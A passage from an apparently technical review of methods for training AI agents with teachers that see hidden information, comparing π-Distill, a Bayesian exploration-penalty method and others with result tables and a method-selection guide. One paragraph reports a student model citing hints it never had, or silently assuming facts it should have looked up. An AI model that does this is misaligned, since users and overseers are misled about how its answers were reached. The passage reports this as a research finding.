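
| Training | Travel planning | Retail service | Airline service (no training tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reward alone | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the stronger agent's full reasoning, then reward | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
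| Reward with a penalty for departing from the informed teacher | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill (range across three values of α) | 40.7–44.1% | 29.7–31.1% | 7.3–12.0% |

π-Distill did better than reward alone in every column, and on the two kinds of task it trained on it also beat a method that had the stronger agent's private reasoning. The airline test has only 50 tasks, so differences there are uncertain.

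Training only the teacher or only the student can fail. When Penaloza and colleagues trained only the teacher and gave it just the names of tools as hints, it soon learned to ignore them and behaved almost the same with or without them. It also did worse than a model trained on reward alone. When they trained only the student on travel planning, some hints made the teacher worse from the start, so the student had little to learn from its runs. Training both equally was the safest choice and came last in only one of 16 comparisons.

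They also noticed that words referring to the hidden material, such as "hint", were much more likely with the hints than without them. They added a penalty for using these words, which made little difference to final performance. The penalty can stop a student from citing hints it doesn't have, but it can't detect when the student assumes an order number it should have looked up and doesn't mention a hint.

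### Putting a price on exploration

The reward-based methods described so far all need someone to score the student's attempts. Vuorio and colleagues address the case where a developer has only demonstrations, a simulator and some idea of how much to penalise exploration. Their method first infers the experts' goals by looking for rewards under which their behaviour makes sense. It then adds the assumed penalty for exploratory actions and trains a policy to do as well as possible without knowing the hidden context.

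The first step has to account for what the experts knew. In one test, a better route was closed 90 per cent of the time, and the experts then took an unpleasant one. A method that ignored the closures could infer that they preferred the unpleasant route, and the policy it produced did worse. Vuorio and colleagues avoided this mistake by inferring which situation each expert was in.

The developer can't learn the value of exploration from the demonstrations, because the experts never explore. Vuorio and colleagues therefore set the reward for exploration to k times the largest possible reward, with a probability distribution over k to express the developer's uncertainty. In the tiger problem described earlier, the gold is worth 10, so the true penalty of 1 for listening corresponds to k = −0.1. If listening always works and we ignore discounting, listening once and then taking the gold gives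 10k + 10, while opening a door at random gives −45 on average. Listening is better whenever k is above −5.5. Meeting the tiger is so bad that the developer could overestimate the penalty for listening fiftyfold and still get the right behaviour.

Setting k too high causes the opposite failure. In the experiments, the agent listened more and found the gold more often as the average value of k approached 1, but when the average reached 1, the agent could listen forever without opening a door. In a larger maze with images as input, a middle range of values produced about as much exploration as a hand-written reward. When exploration had no assumed value, the agent started by choosing a door at random.

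This method needs no reward signal, but the developer still has to supply much of the information a reward signal would contain. Vuorio and colleagues chose the limits of −100 and 10 to reflect how bad failure is, and they assumed they knew which actions count as exploration. They also gave the agent the exact rule for updating its beliefs about the hidden context, which nobody has for a conversation. The idea is easier to transfer to conversations than the algorithm. A developer with only well-informed example answers can still decide how large a penalty a search or a question to the user should carry, and train with that penalty.

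### Choosing a method

| Method | Task reward | Teacher that can be queried | Environment | Access to the hidden context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Only to find failed runs | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the student's own runs |
| Shorter context in self-distillation | No | Yes, a copy of the student | No | Yes, to write the hints |
| RAIL | Yes | No, training creates the teacher | Yes | Yes, matched with the student's inputs |
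| ADVISOR | Yes | Usually | Yes | Only through the teacher |
| π-Distill | Yes | Yes, the same model with hints | Yes | Yes, from successful runs |
| Bayesian method | No, but needs assumed rewards | No | Simulator | No, but needs a way to infer it |
| Reward alone | Yes | No | For tools and questions | Only to score attempts |
| "I don't know" labels | No | No | No | Yes, to check what the student knows |

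The best options for single factual answers are "I don't know" labels that match what the student knows, or a reward that penalises errors. If the student can search once deployed, it should also be able to search during training. The safeguards that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and filtering out unknown facts, protect what the student already knows but don't teach it when to search. LEAP and π-Distill help little when the answer ends before the student can discover anything.

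When the student reasons at length, it can often work out what the teacher was given, so a developer has more options. The easiest first step is to train with a teacher that isn't given the solution, then test whether giving it a category or short hint helps. If the teacher writes the training text, an agreement check like the one in GATES can filter out unreliable answers. Rewarding the student's own full-length attempts takes far more computing time, but it doesn't favour reasoning that only someone with the solution could have written.

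Agents can gain the most from informed teachers because they can search for what the teacher was told. LEAP suits a developer who can identify failed runs and has a teacher that can correct them without revealing the privileged information. π-Distill suits a developer who can score every run and has records of a stronger agent's actions but not its reasoning. For robots and simulated agents, ADVISOR works with an existing teacher, while RAIL is an option if the developer can train a new one. The Bayesian method is so far practical only in small environments where someone can list the ways to explore.
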